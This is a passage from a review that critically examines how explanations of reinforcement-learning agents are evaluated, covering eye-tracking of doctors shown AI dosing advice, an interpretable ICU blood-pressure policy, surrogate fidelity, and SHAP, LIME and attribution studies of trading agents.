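Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors study explanations more closely when the advice is dangerous, as they might if explanations help them catch it. They counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

| Area | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Explanations | 75 | 94 |

The increase for the whole screen was statistically significant and came almost entirely from the recommendation itself. Average fixations on the explanations rose by a quarter, but this increase was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had too few doctors to detect such a difference, so the study does not show that the explanations failed. The published intervals imply a difference of 19 fixations, give or take about 23, which is compatible with no increase or with one of more than half.

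The test treated the gaze data from the safe and unsafe cases as if they came from separate groups of people, although the same 19 doctors supplied both. Comparing each doctor's gaze between the two kinds of case would probably have given a more precise answer.

Even so, Festor and colleagues say that the finding casts doubt on using explanations to protect against unsafe advice. The experiment gives little basis for this, partly because the sample was small and partly because each patient's four explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers kept them the same to simplify the design, since varying their quality would have required more groups. As a result, nothing in the explanations themselves could warn a doctor that the advice was unsafe. At best, a doctor might have noticed that they suited one dose better than another.

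The doctors also needed explanations less than they would in many real cases. They had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, and the unsafe recommendations were extreme, so the recommended dose alone often alarmed them. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice either. An explanation would be more useful when the dose looks reasonable but the way the agent arrived at it is flawed.

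### Looking and using

One advantage of measuring gaze is that doctors can't exaggerate it to please the researcher, as they can a rating. But a doctor may look at an explanation without using it.

Doctors can look at an explanation for a long time because it is helpful, confusing or wordy. Allowing for its size on the screen, they looked at the explanation made of past training examples about 6 times as much as chance would predict, the most of the four explanations. They looked at the chart of important measurements the least, at about 3 times chance. Yet they rated the training examples least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. The training examples were mostly text and the chart was mostly a picture, so the doctors may have needed longer to read the examples.

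The ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four. Nagendran and colleagues take this as further evidence that ratings alone don't fully capture how doctors use explanations. It could equally be evidence that fixations don't fully capture it. Also, with 19 doctors, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so a weaker one could have gone undetected.

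People tend to blink less when they concentrate. The doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI screen and its explanations, and 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, the chart and the monitor. Their blink rates therefore suggest that they paid less attention to the AI than their fixations indicate. Neither measure was clearly related to how far the advice changed a doctor's doses.

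Doctors also knew that the researchers were tracking their eyes. They wore the glasses with a laptop in a rucksack, and at the start of each case they had to point to the part of the handover note they were reading. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) raises the problem of measuring attention to an explanation without affecting it. Its participants paid more attention to explanations that surprised them. If doctors do the same, an explanation that confirms what they already think might get only a glance and still influence their decision.

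*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, had the comparison group that the simulation lacked. The researchers asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. Participants received advice that the researchers had written beforehand and deliberately made wrong for six of the images. Half the participants could also open a card showing which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for. The table shows the results when the advice was wrong.

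| | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts between advice and X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Seconds spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The first two differences show that an explanation can make people look harder at the evidence when the advice is wrong, though some of the extra looking was just people following the card's directions on where to look. Han and colleagues don't treat the third difference as evidence of better diagnosis, and they warn that gaze can't establish that a person understood or verified anything. People who had the card still accepted more than four in ten of the wrong recommendations.

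### What invented advice can test

Researchers often invent the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and seven of those experiments simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers decide when the advice is wrong and show every participant the same mistake, without harming any patients.

An experiment of this kind can test whether explanations are useful. The researchers would give all the doctors the same invented advice, show explanations to a random half, and check whether that half stops more of the unsafe treatments without stopping more of the safe ones. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that fit this design. One is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice, and the other is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when given wrong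 advice. Both require an initial decision and a known right answer. The simulation came close to this design because it recorded initial doses and had labels for safe and unsafe advice, but it had no group without explanations.

Experiments of this kind cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because no policy produced the recommendations. The researchers listed five measurements as the most important to a recommendation, but there was no policy whose output could change, so altering a measurement would not have tested the list. The explanation could still be medically sensible or absurd.

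Because the simulation's explanations were written by hand, a good usefulness rating would also have limited meaning. People naturally write explanations that make sense to a doctor, but there may be no such explanation for a real agent's advice. Doctors in the simulation rated the invented explanations 3.2 on a scale that ended at 4, while doctors in the 2023 experiment rated real ones about 2 on a scale that ended at 5. The two experiments differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a researcher who tests only invented explanations could easily overestimate how well doctors will receive computed ones.

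The 2023 experiment used a real policy, real patients and an explanation computed from the policy's groups. The researchers could have checked that explanation against the policy's table, as Sivaraman and colleagues could have checked theirs, but they report no such test.

The group already has the material for an experiment that could test both properties. Many of the 20,079 moments at which the AI Clinician recommended something hazardous must be usable as realistic cases. Researchers could present these alongside safe recommendations from the same policy, and show a random half of the doctors explanations computed from it. They could then compare the two groups' decisions to see whether the explanations helped doctors catch the mistakes, and check the explanations against the policy to see whether they were true.

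## A blood pressure policy built to be read by clinicians

The AI Clinician's 750-row table is too long and cryptic for a doctor to read, so researchers had to add explanations to it. An alternative is a policy that is interpretable by design because it is small enough to read in full. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, built one with 19 rows for patients with low blood pressure in intensive care. It gives advice only in situations where doctors treat similar patients differently, and otherwise leaves doctors to their usual practice.

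### Finding where doctors disagree

The data came from 15,653 stays at the Boston hospital whose records also trained the AI Clinician. In every stay, the patient's mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) fell below 65 mmHg at least three times. Zhang and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each stay into hourly steps, with 123 variables at each step. They set aside a quarter of the stays for testing and kept only the hours with low pressure, which left 102,844 steps for training. The policy chooses among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, and both, but does not specify doses.

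To find disagreements, the researchers need a measure of how alike two patients are. A random forest picks the 20 variables that best predict which treatment doctors gave, and clinicians add others they consider important. A program then learns a weight w for each variable, and the similarity of patients x and x′ is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j-x'_j)^2\Bigr)$$

Two patients score 1 if they are identical, and closer to 0 the more they differ. The larger a variable's weight, the more a difference in that variable lowers the score. The program chooses the weights that best predict the doctors' treatments.

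Two patients are neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.95, and a treatment counts as an option if at least 20 neighbours received it. Suppose a patient has 300 neighbours, of whom 200 received nothing, 70 a vasopressor, 25 fluids and 5 both. This patient has three options, so the moment is a decision point. If 285 neighbours had received nothing and 15 a vasopressor, the patient would have only one option and the policy would give no advice. This rule keeps the policy from recommending treatments that doctors hardly ever gave to such patients, which the AI Clinician often recommended.

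A clustering program then starts with all the decision points in one group and splits it into smaller ones. It splits a group if patients who received different treatments differ, on average, by more than one standard deviation on any measurement. It also splits a group if too many patients leave it and soon return, because such loops would let the agent put off the outcome forever. The process produces nineteen groups, called decision regions.

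Zhang and colleagues represent each stay as a sequence of these regions, ending in survival or death. They count what followed each treatment to calculate the best one for each region, much as Komorowski and colleagues did for their 750 states.

All the hours of a visit count as one decision, which could bias the results. A patient who recovers within an hour may leave the region before receiving a drug, while one who stays for six hours has six chances to receive one. "No treatment" could therefore look good partly because it includes the quick recoveries.

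### Estimated performance

The researchers trained three policies with different rewards and scored them on the held-out patients. The score combines blood pressure during the stay with survival at the end, and higher is better.

| Policy | Estimated score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Rewarded for blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Rewarded for low risk of death | −0.48 | 785 |
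| Rewarded for survival | −0.30 | 705 |

The effective sample size is a rough measure of how many patients an estimate depends on after reweighting. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 125, the effective sample size is only about 3. These policies keep most of the sample because they stay close to what doctors do. Zhang and colleagues also capped the largest weights, which makes an estimate less variable but can bias it.

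All three policies scored better than current practice, but the scores combine blood pressure with survival, so no one can convert them into lives saved. Zhang and colleagues warn that a promising estimate doesn't guarantee that a policy is effective or even safe.

The researchers also report a larger gain over current practice than in an earlier version, which they credit to clinicians' feedback. But that feedback led them to add variables and concentrate on hours with a blood pressure below 65, so the two versions were tested differently. The larger gain is therefore weak evidence that the advice got better.

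### What a clinician sees

One chart shows what each policy recommends in each of the 19 regions, beside what doctors did. Another lists the average measurements of patients in each region. For any region, a clinician can look up how patients' measurements changed after each treatment and which regions the patients moved to next.

The charts make questionable advice easy to find. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressor and needed extra oxygen, so doctors may have hesitated to give more fluid in case it entered the lungs. The policies tended to recommend both treatments anyway. In regions 17 and 18, where patients had the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment.

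Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save those patients, so the agent learned that treatment made little difference. Ren and Liao suspected something similar when their sepsis policy reduced treatment for very sick patients. The charts show what the policy recommends, but they can't be used to confirm why. Zhang's team also read the notes on 50 patients whose treatment had differed from the policy's advice. They found general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for particular decisions.

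The averages also describe only a typical patient in each region, not the region's boundaries. If two regions have average pressures of 58 and 62, a clinician can't tell from the chart where a patient with a pressure of 60 belongs. Zhang and colleagues hope to turn the advice into guidelines that need no computer at the bedside, but they would first have to replace the clustering with rules a person can apply.

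Clinicians commented on several versions of the policy. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version with 33 groups. For that version, intensive care doctors discussed each case and said whether the advice made sense or might reflect a hidden difference between patients. Neither paper gives the number of clinicians or a fixed set of questions, or compares the charts with another display. The 2021 paper's claim that such a discussion would be impossible with an opaque policy is too strong. The clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study criticised the AI Clinician's advice in detail, although they could do so only one patient at a time.

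### Copying an opaque policy

Zhang and colleagues' chart shows the policy that produces the advice. Researchers can instead train an opaque neural network policy and then fit a simpler model, often a decision tree, to copy its choices. This surrogate can look much like a readable policy, but the neural network still produces the advice.

Surrogate fidelity measures how well it does so. For a set of states D, a policy π and a surrogate π̂, it is

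$$F_D=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\bigr]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a policy recommends no treatment in 950 of 1,000 states and a vasopressor in the other 50. The table compares two possible surrogates.

| Surrogate | Overall agreement | Vasopressor states it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Always names "no treatment" | 95% | 0 of 50 |
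| Looks for signs of shock, with 60 false alarms | 93% | 40 of 50 |

The surrogate that always predicts "no treatment" has the higher fidelity, but it misses every case in which the policy would treat. Researchers can detect this by calculating agreement separately for each action and averaging the results, which gives 50 per cent for that surrogate and about 87 per cent for the other.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents one such lopsided policy, a successor to the blood pressure policy. The successor gives advice only when enough similar records support it and, with the paper's settings, defers to the doctor more than 95 per cent of the time. A surrogate that always output "defer" would therefore match it more than 95 per cent of the time but leave out all of its advice.

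For doses on a continuous scale, researchers often measure the average squared error instead, as in *ORCAID* (2026), a method for turning such policies into rules. This average can also hide exceptions. A surrogate that is wrong by 0.1 in each of 100 cases has the same average squared error as one that is right in 99 and wrong by 1 in the other, and that single error might be a dangerous overdose.

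Fidelity also depends on which states researchers use. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, notes that these could be the states the original policy encounters, those the surrogate would encounter if it were in control, or a selection of important ones. He cites decision trees that copied car-driving policies. The largest trees agreed with the originals more than 99.9 per cent of the time on new data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

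Bewley concludes that researchers must decide what the tree is for. They should judge a tree that will drive the car by how well it drives. A tree used to study the original policy should copy that policy's mistakes, because researchers could miss them if the tree drives better than the original.

A surrogate can agree perfectly with a policy and still give the wrong reasons for its choices. On the invented ward where lactate and blood pressure are always either both normal or both abnormal, the rule "give a vasopressor if lactate is high" agrees with the policy for every patient, even though the policy uses only blood pressure. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the values of the features that matter most to the surrogate and check whether the original agent's behaviour changes. On the ward, shuffling lactate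 would leave the policy's choices unchanged, which would show that the rule gives the wrong reason. *CDT* (2020) also recommends training several surrogates in the same way and comparing them to check stability.

Medical researchers still use surrogates. *DeepEN* (2025) trained random forests to predict the choices of its policy for tube feeding in intensive care, then ranked the variables by importance. It left out earlier feeding levels to focus on clinically meaningful variables. But if the policy relies on those levels, as Gross's sepsis policy relied on earlier doses, the ranking can't reveal it.

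### Should high-stakes policies be readable?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with separate explanations. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Anyone looking for a fault then has to check both the model and the explanation. Rudin adds that people often have relevant information that a model lacks, and they can't adjust its advice sensibly unless they know what information it already uses. The clinicians who wanted an ultrasound scan before accepting the AI Clinician's advice had this problem.

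Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful measurements. In her work on New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

This evidence comes from prediction, where the truth eventually becomes known. Nobody finds out how a patient would have done on another treatment, so it is much harder to tell whether a simpler treatment policy leads to more deaths. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) uses decision trees to predict which treatment doctors will choose, then recommends the most common choice in each group of patients. A neural network predicted doctors' choices slightly better than a tree for sepsis, but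 a combination of trees did better than the network for rheumatoid arthritis.

They then estimated how well several sepsis policies would perform, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' current practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment, from trees | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Deep Q-learning (a neural network) | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

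Taken at face value, these estimates put the readable policy 15 points below the neural network, but they would also justify choosing treatments at random. The estimates for the network and for random treatment each rest on the equivalent of fewer than two patients, so they provide almost no evidence of how much performance is lost by using a simpler policy. The tree policy has a larger effective sample because it stays close to normal practice, not because it is readable. But a policy that recommends the most common treatment can't identify a better one that few doctors use.

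A more serious objection to readable policies is that they can rest on misleading data. The decision regions are, by design, places where the recorded measurements don't explain the doctors' choices. If some doctors simply prefer vasopressors, comparing their patients is informative. But if doctors gave the drug to patients who looked sicker than their measurements indicated, the drug would seem harmful even in a clear chart, just as a large dose could in the AI Clinician's table. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some regions may have this problem.

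*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* shows another way a clear rule can mislead. Its decision tree uses the patient's current dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and then either age or blood pressure to decide whether to add a second drug. The estimated death rate was 27.9 per cent on the patients used to build the tree. A fairer estimate, from patients left out of the fitting, was 37.9 per cent, no better than the 37.0 per cent for giving everyone the same strategy. A doctor could easily understand the tree without noticing that tailoring treatment in this way did not lower the estimated death rate.

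Opaque policies can also be inspected. Gross examined his without a surrogate, partly by model checking, which calculates the exact probability of events such as survival when a policy acts in a mathematical model of patients. These probabilities are exact only for the model, and they would reflect any hidden differences between the patients whose records were used to build it.

For treatment decisions based on a few dozen familiar measurements, a readable policy is still the better starting point, because doctors can challenge its rules directly and the evidence that it performs worse is weak. But its designers have to test whether doctors can read it. In a survey for *POETREE* (2022), which builds decision trees that adapt to a patient's history, people rated a simple fixed tree easiest to understand, but that tree matched the doctors' actions poorly.

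People can also answer questions about an agent correctly when the explanation they were shown is inaccurate. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tested graphs that summarise how navigation agents behave. For three agents with added safety measures, the graphs matched only 32 to 34 per cent of the agents' actions, yet people who saw them answered 72 to 81 per cent of questions correctly. The questions were fairly general, such as whether the agent would reach its goal safely, and participants had also watched videos of the agents.

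Evidence from clinicians is scarce. Sharma and colleagues say that a doctor could review their policy's rare recommendations much faster than those of other methods, but they report no timings. Matsson and colleagues compare their arthritis trees with treatment guidelines, which checks the content of the rules but not whether a clinician would understand them. Reviewers can also accept recommendations too readily. Zhang and colleagues found a medical rationale for withholding treatment in regions 17 and 18, but a reviewer might find one just as easily for a deliberately wrong recommendation.

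## Portfolio and trading agents

Trading agents are easier to judge than sepsis agents because once the market closes, anyone can work out what a different portfolio would have earned that day, at least for an investor too small to move prices. Researchers can therefore calculate the best portfolio for any past day and compare an agent's portfolio with it. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge an agent, but it doesn't show whether an explanation of the agent is true.

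### Comparing an agent with perfect hindsight

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Guan and Liu, 2021) studies agents that divide money among the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Each day, the agent sees how the shares have moved together and four technical indicators for each company, which traders calculate from recent prices. MACD compares a short-term average price with a longer-term one, RSI compares recent gains with recent losses, CCI measures how far the price is from its recent average, and ADX measures the strength of a trend. The agent then chooses portfolio weights that add up to 1. The reward is the logarithm of the portfolio's growth over the day, ignoring trading costs.

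Guan and Liu want one number per indicator per day, which they call its feature weight. They start with integrated gradients, applied to the agent's Q value, with a baseline in which the indicator is zero for every company, and they add up the results for all 30 companies. They then treat the Q value as a sum of future returns and replace the slopes with coefficients from a linear regression. If company i has portfolio weight wᵢ, and yᵢ is its closing price divided by the previous one, the regression is

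$$w_i y_i=c_0+c_1f_{i1}+c_2f_{i2}+c_3f_{i3}+c_4f_{i4}+\varepsilon_i$$

where fᵢₖ is the company's value of indicator k and εᵢ is the error. The agent's feature weight for indicator k on day t becomes

$$M_k(t)=\sum_i f_{ik}(t)\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[c_k(t)+\sum_{l=1}^{\infty}\gamma^l\,l^{-\alpha}\,c_k(t+l)\Bigr]$$

The factor with α reflects an assumption that an indicator's value today is less related to its values further in the future. The paper doesn't report the value of α.

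This final formula contains no slopes of the neural network. Its coefficients describe differences between companies on the same day, not how the agent would respond if an indicator changed. Suppose the agent buys companies with a high MACD and ignores RSI. Companies that have been rising tend to have high values of both, so RSI could still get a large coefficient. Because daily price ratios are close to 1, wᵢyᵢ is nearly the same as wᵢ, so the regression also mostly describes which indicators go with large holdings rather than the agent's forecast.

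For comparison, Guan and Liu use the day's actual returns to construct the portfolio that would have had the highest return after a penalty for risk. They run the same regression on this hindsight portfolio to get reference feature weights. They define prediction power as the correlation between the agent's four feature weights and the four reference weights, averaged over the test days. The single-step version uses the reference weights for the same day, and the multi-step version uses their average over 20 days.

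The study trained two agents, using the common methods PPO and A2C, on prices from January 2009 to June 2020 and tested them on the next 14 months. It also tested four machine learning methods that predict each share's return and then calculate a portfolio. In the table, the Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by how much the returns vary.

| Method | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Single-step correlation | Multi-step correlation |
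|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 35.0% | 2.11 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| A2C agent | 34.0% | 2.04 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| Support vector machine | 26.2% | 1.53 | 0.034 | −0.006 |
| Linear regression | 17.6% | 0.59 | 0.055 | −0.030 |
| Decision tree | 10.8% | 0.45 | 0.068 | −0.030 |
| Random forest | 6.5% | 0.36 | 0.052 | −0.015 |
| Dow Jones index | 31.2% | 2.00 | – | – |

Guan and Liu conclude that the agents traded better because of their stronger multi-step prediction power. The evidence for this is weak. The highest average correlation is only 0.09. They test whether each of the 12 correlations is above zero, and only the PPO agent's multi-step result is significant at the 5 per cent level. If all 12 true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result.

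They also expected methods with higher prediction power, whether single-step or multi-step, to perform better. Across the six methods, multi-step prediction power has a correlation of about 0.90 with the Sharpe ratio. But the correlation for single-step prediction power is about −0.94, so the methods that matched the day's reference best tended to perform worst. Six methods in one rising market are too few to establish either pattern, but it is hard to justify accepting the first as an explanation of performance while ignoring the second.

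The hindsight portfolio may also be an odd standard. Guan and Liu report a risk penalty strength of 0.5 for the machine learning methods. Suppose the hindsight investor uses the same value, the day's best share gains 3 per cent, the next best gains 2.5 per cent, and each has a daily standard deviation of 2 per cent. Splitting the money equally between them would lower the return by 0.0025 compared with holding only the best, while the whole risk penalty for holding only the best is 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0002. The investor would therefore put nearly everything into one company, and the reference weights would mostly reflect that company's indicators.

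### A true explanation can score −1

A more basic limitation of prediction power is that it can give a faithful explanation a low score. Suppose there are only two indicators, A and B, and an agent trades only on A. A faithful explanation gives them the weights (1, 0). If returns over the following weeks depend only on B, the reference weights are (0, 1), and the correlation between the two sets of weights is −1. The table shows how this agent's explanations would score in different markets.

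| What returns depended on | Explanation of the agent | Is it true? | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0) | Yes | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | No | 1 |
| A | (1, 0) | Yes | 1 |
| A | (0, 1) | No | −1 |

The agent is the same in every row, so a true explanation should get the same score whatever the market does. A researcher who chose between explanation methods by their prediction power would prefer the false explanation exactly when the agent was trading on the wrong thing, which is when a manager most needs the true one.

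Guan and Liu use the measure to explain the agents' returns and never claim that it tests whether the feature weights are accurate. Even for that purpose, it is nearly circular, because an agent scores high if its large holdings resemble those of the most profitable portfolio, and such holdings tend to make money. A manager also can't learn from the results whether the agent buys or sells when a company's RSI is high.

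Researchers can check the feature weights without knowing what the market did next. They could alter one company's recent prices, recalculate its four indicators so that they stay consistent with each other, and see whether the agent changes its holdings. This would take little effort because researchers can run the agent's network as often as they like.

### SHAP and LIME on five shares

De-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2025) explain the portfolio weights themselves, which is closer to what a manager would want to know. In *Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent*, published in PLOS ONE, they trained a PPO agent to divide money among Apple, Adobe, Alibaba, Sony, Visa and cash. They trained it on prices from 2015 and 2016 and explained its 2017 decisions. The agent's inputs are the opening, highest, lowest and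 closing prices of each share, for a total of 20 features.

The researchers saved the agent's states and actions during training, fitted a random forest to them as a surrogate for the agent, and calculated Shapley values for the forest. They report no figure for how closely the forest matched the agent. If they saved every step of the 100 passes through the data, the forest also learned from choices the agent made before it was fully trained.

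Apple's closing price was the most important feature. Adobe's opening price ranked second and its highest price ranked last, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent uses early trading in Adobe to gauge the market's mood. When they averaged feature importance by company, Apple ranked first, followed by Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony.

However, those four prices are almost the same number. Suppose Adobe opens at $140, trades between $139 and $142, and closes at $141. A random forest can use any of the four to separate days when Adobe was expensive from days when it was cheap. The price it ranks as most important may be an accident of how the forest was built, and the agent's network might rely on a different one. This problem affects the ranking of companies less than the ranking of prices within a company, although technology shares often rise and fall together too.

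The LIME example shows how easily people can misread these displays. On the day in question, the agent put 21 per cent of the money in Apple, its highest allocation to that share. de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues write that Visa's highest price on the previous day contributed 1.02 to this allocation and Alibaba's closing price 0.96. But the whole allocation was only 0.21, and they report no significant negative contributions that could offset these figures. The two figures are almost certainly the scaled prices of Visa and Alibaba, which LIME usually prints beside the contributions, so the researchers who produced the explanation seem to have mistaken the inputs for their contributions.

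An equal split among five shares and cash would have given Apple about 17 per cent, so even its highest allocation was only four percentage points above that. Any contributions would have had to account for this difference.

The way they scaled the prices also raises doubts about the agent. They divided each price by the closing price on the last day of the dataset. If that was the end of the test year, as the description implies, a scaled price of 0.7 means the share will gain about 43 per cent by then. An agent that learned to buy shares with low scaled prices could look successful, and a faithful explanation might show that it relied on information no investor could have had. They interpret the features only as signs of market sentiment.

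To check whether the Shapley values could be trusted, the researchers calculated them 50 times with different random seeds and found almost no variation. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the values reflect how the agent makes decisions. A program that always named Apple's closing price as the most important feature, without examining the agent, would be repeatable too. The study doesn't report changing a feature to see whether the agent's allocation changed, so it doesn't test faithfulness.

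The study didn't consult investors either. Its example is a hypothetical investor who wonders why Alibaba's opening price led the agent to buy more Apple. The investor remembers good news about Alibaba that lifted the whole technology sector, and comes to trust the agent more. If the chart had shown the opposite effect, the same investor could have reasoned that good news about Alibaba drew money away from Apple. The preprint, *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent* (2024), leaves tests with real investors to future work. The same LIME figures appear in the preprint and the journal version, but the preprint names Yahoo Finance as the source of the prices, while the journal version names Investing.com, Wind and a private fund.

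The journal version claims that its method can explain decisions during trading, while those of four earlier studies, including Guan and Liu's, explain only the trained model. This is unfair to Guan and Liu, who calculated feature weights for each of the 295 days in their trading period.

### Hiding inputs from a stand-in

Portelli's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Malta, *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, has more explicit checks. Portelli trained four agents to trade the Dow Jones companies daily, using PPO, A2C, DDPG and TD3. The training data covered January 2009 to June 2020, and the test data covered July 2020 to June 2021. For each company, an agent chooses a number between −1 (sell as much as allowed) and 1 (buy as much as allowed). Each agent has more than 200 inputs because every company has its own prices and indicators.

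Portelli calculated feature attributions with SHAP, integrated gradients, a combination of the two called GradientSHAP, and plain gradients. Bollinger bands, which are lines above and below a share's 20-day average price, were among the most important inputs for all four agents. To test whether the SHAP ranking was faithful, he hid the top-ranked inputs, the bottom-ranked inputs, or a random selection. If the ranking is right, hiding the top-ranked inputs should do the most damage and the bottom-ranked ones the least.

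He measured how hiding inputs affected a simpler classifier, not the agent itself. The classifier predicts whether the agent will mainly buy, hold or sell that day. The table shows how often the classifier was right, averaged over different numbers of hidden inputs.

| Agent | Nothing hidden | Top-ranked hidden | Random inputs hidden | Bottom-ranked hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.0% | 42.9% | 50.4% | 54.1% |
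| A2C | 44.4% | 44.9% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DDPG | 50.8% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| TD3 | 47.6% | 51.8% | 46.1% | 51.3% |

Only PPO clearly shows the expected pattern. For A2C, the differences are too small to mean much. For DDPG and TD3, the classifier did better with the supposedly most important inputs hidden than with random inputs hidden or with everything visible. Portelli describes the results for these two agents as weaker but in the expected direction, although the comparison with random inputs goes in the opposite direction.

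These results don't establish whether the SHAP ranking is faithful to the agents. Even with every input visible, the classifier was wrong about half the time. If hiding an input doesn't change the classifier's predictions, the classifier may never have used that input, even though the agent did. The success with PPO is also weaker evidence than it seems, because hiding inputs was shown to damage the classifier's predictions, not the agent's trades. Portelli could have hidden the same inputs from the agents and recorded how their trades changed.

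Hiding an input meant setting it to zero. Because the inputs are scaled from −1 to 1, zero is in the middle of the range, and an agent could treat it as an ordinary price or indicator value. Setting a company's price to zero while leaving its Bollinger bands unchanged could also put the price far outside the bands, which traders usually treat as a signal.

The buy, hold and sell labels also leave out much of what an agent does. Portelli averaged an agent's 30 numbers for the day, one per company, and rounded the result to −1, 0 or 1. An agent that buys as much as possible of 15 companies and sells as much as possible of the other 15 averages zero, so its day is labelled "hold" even though it traded as much as it could. An explanation can therefore predict the label correctly without showing a manager which shares the agent bought.

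SHAP, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP ranked the inputs very similarly, with correlations of roughly 0.92 to 0.98, but this agreement doesn't show that the rankings are faithful, because the three methods rest on related calculations and could share the same errors. Portelli also altered the inputs slightly and measured how much each explanation changed. Plain gradients changed least, yet he considers them the least informative of the four methods, which is a good reason not to treat stability as faithfulness.

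A chart of the ten inputs to which an agent is most sensitive would also give a manager an incomplete explanation. By the plain-gradient measure, the top ten accounted for less than 10 per cent of each agent's total sensitivity, and the top 20 for about 14 to 17 per cent. Portelli calls this moderately concentrated.

Portelli then used regression to link the attributions to the agents' average returns over 60-day periods and concluded that a few indicators account for most of the returns. The test year contains at most 192 such periods, which overlap heavily. If the regression included every price and indicator separately, as its formula implies, it had more inputs than periods. It could then have fitted the returns perfectly even if the attributions were meaningless.

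### Replacing a trading policy with a simpler one

Portelli also fitted small decision trees, with 12 to 15 endpoints, to the buy, hold and sell labels. The trees agreed with the agents on 49 to 58 per cent of days, better than the 34 to 45 per cent achieved by always guessing an agent's most common label. A manager who relied on one of these trees would still be wrong about the agent's overall direction on roughly four or five days in ten.

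The published importances for the trees conflict with the thesis's claim that the trees confirm the attributions because both rely on the same kinds of indicator, including Bollinger bands. For each tree, the importances of MACD, RSI, CCI, a trend indicator and a measure of market turbulence add up to 1, which leaves none for Bollinger bands, although these were prominent in the SHAP rankings. For PPO, turbulence alone accounted for 60 per cent of the tree's importance. The disagreement doesn't show which explanation is wrong, since a tree that predicts one label for the whole portfolio has a different task from an agent that trades 30 shares, but it does mean that neither explanation can be used to confirm the other.

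*AlphaPortfolio* (Cong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier and more prominent attempt to simplify a trading policy. It builds portfolios directly with deep reinforcement learning, then distils the policy into a simpler, readable model. Other researchers disagree about how much this explains. Guan and Liu describe AlphaPortfolio as using an attention model, a network that learns how much weight to give different parts of its input, and object that it doesn't explain the agent's decisions in proper financial terms. Portelli credits it with linking explanations to returns, but lists it among studies that rely on a single method or mostly on visual inspection.

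A distilled trading policy needs the same checks as any other surrogate, and agreement with the original agent can be even more misleading for portfolios than for drug doses. Suppose an agent keeps 90 per cent of the money in the same mix of shares as the index and uses the other 10 per cent for its own bets. A simple model that always recommends the index mix would agree with the agent about at least 90 per cent of the money, and on most days the two portfolios would earn nearly the same return. But the model would leave out every decision that distinguishes the agent from an index fund, and a manager would want those decisions explained. It makes more sense to compare how the two portfolios' holdings differ from the index.

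AlphaStock (2019), which shares three authors with AlphaPortfolio, also uses attention networks. According to de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues, AlphaStock tests how sensitive its agent is to different features and summarizes the agent's strategy as buying shares with high long-term growth, low volatility and high intrinsic value that have recently become undervalued. This summary sounds like advice from an investment textbook, which makes it plausible and easy to remember, but also easy to accept without asking how often the agent breaks the rule.

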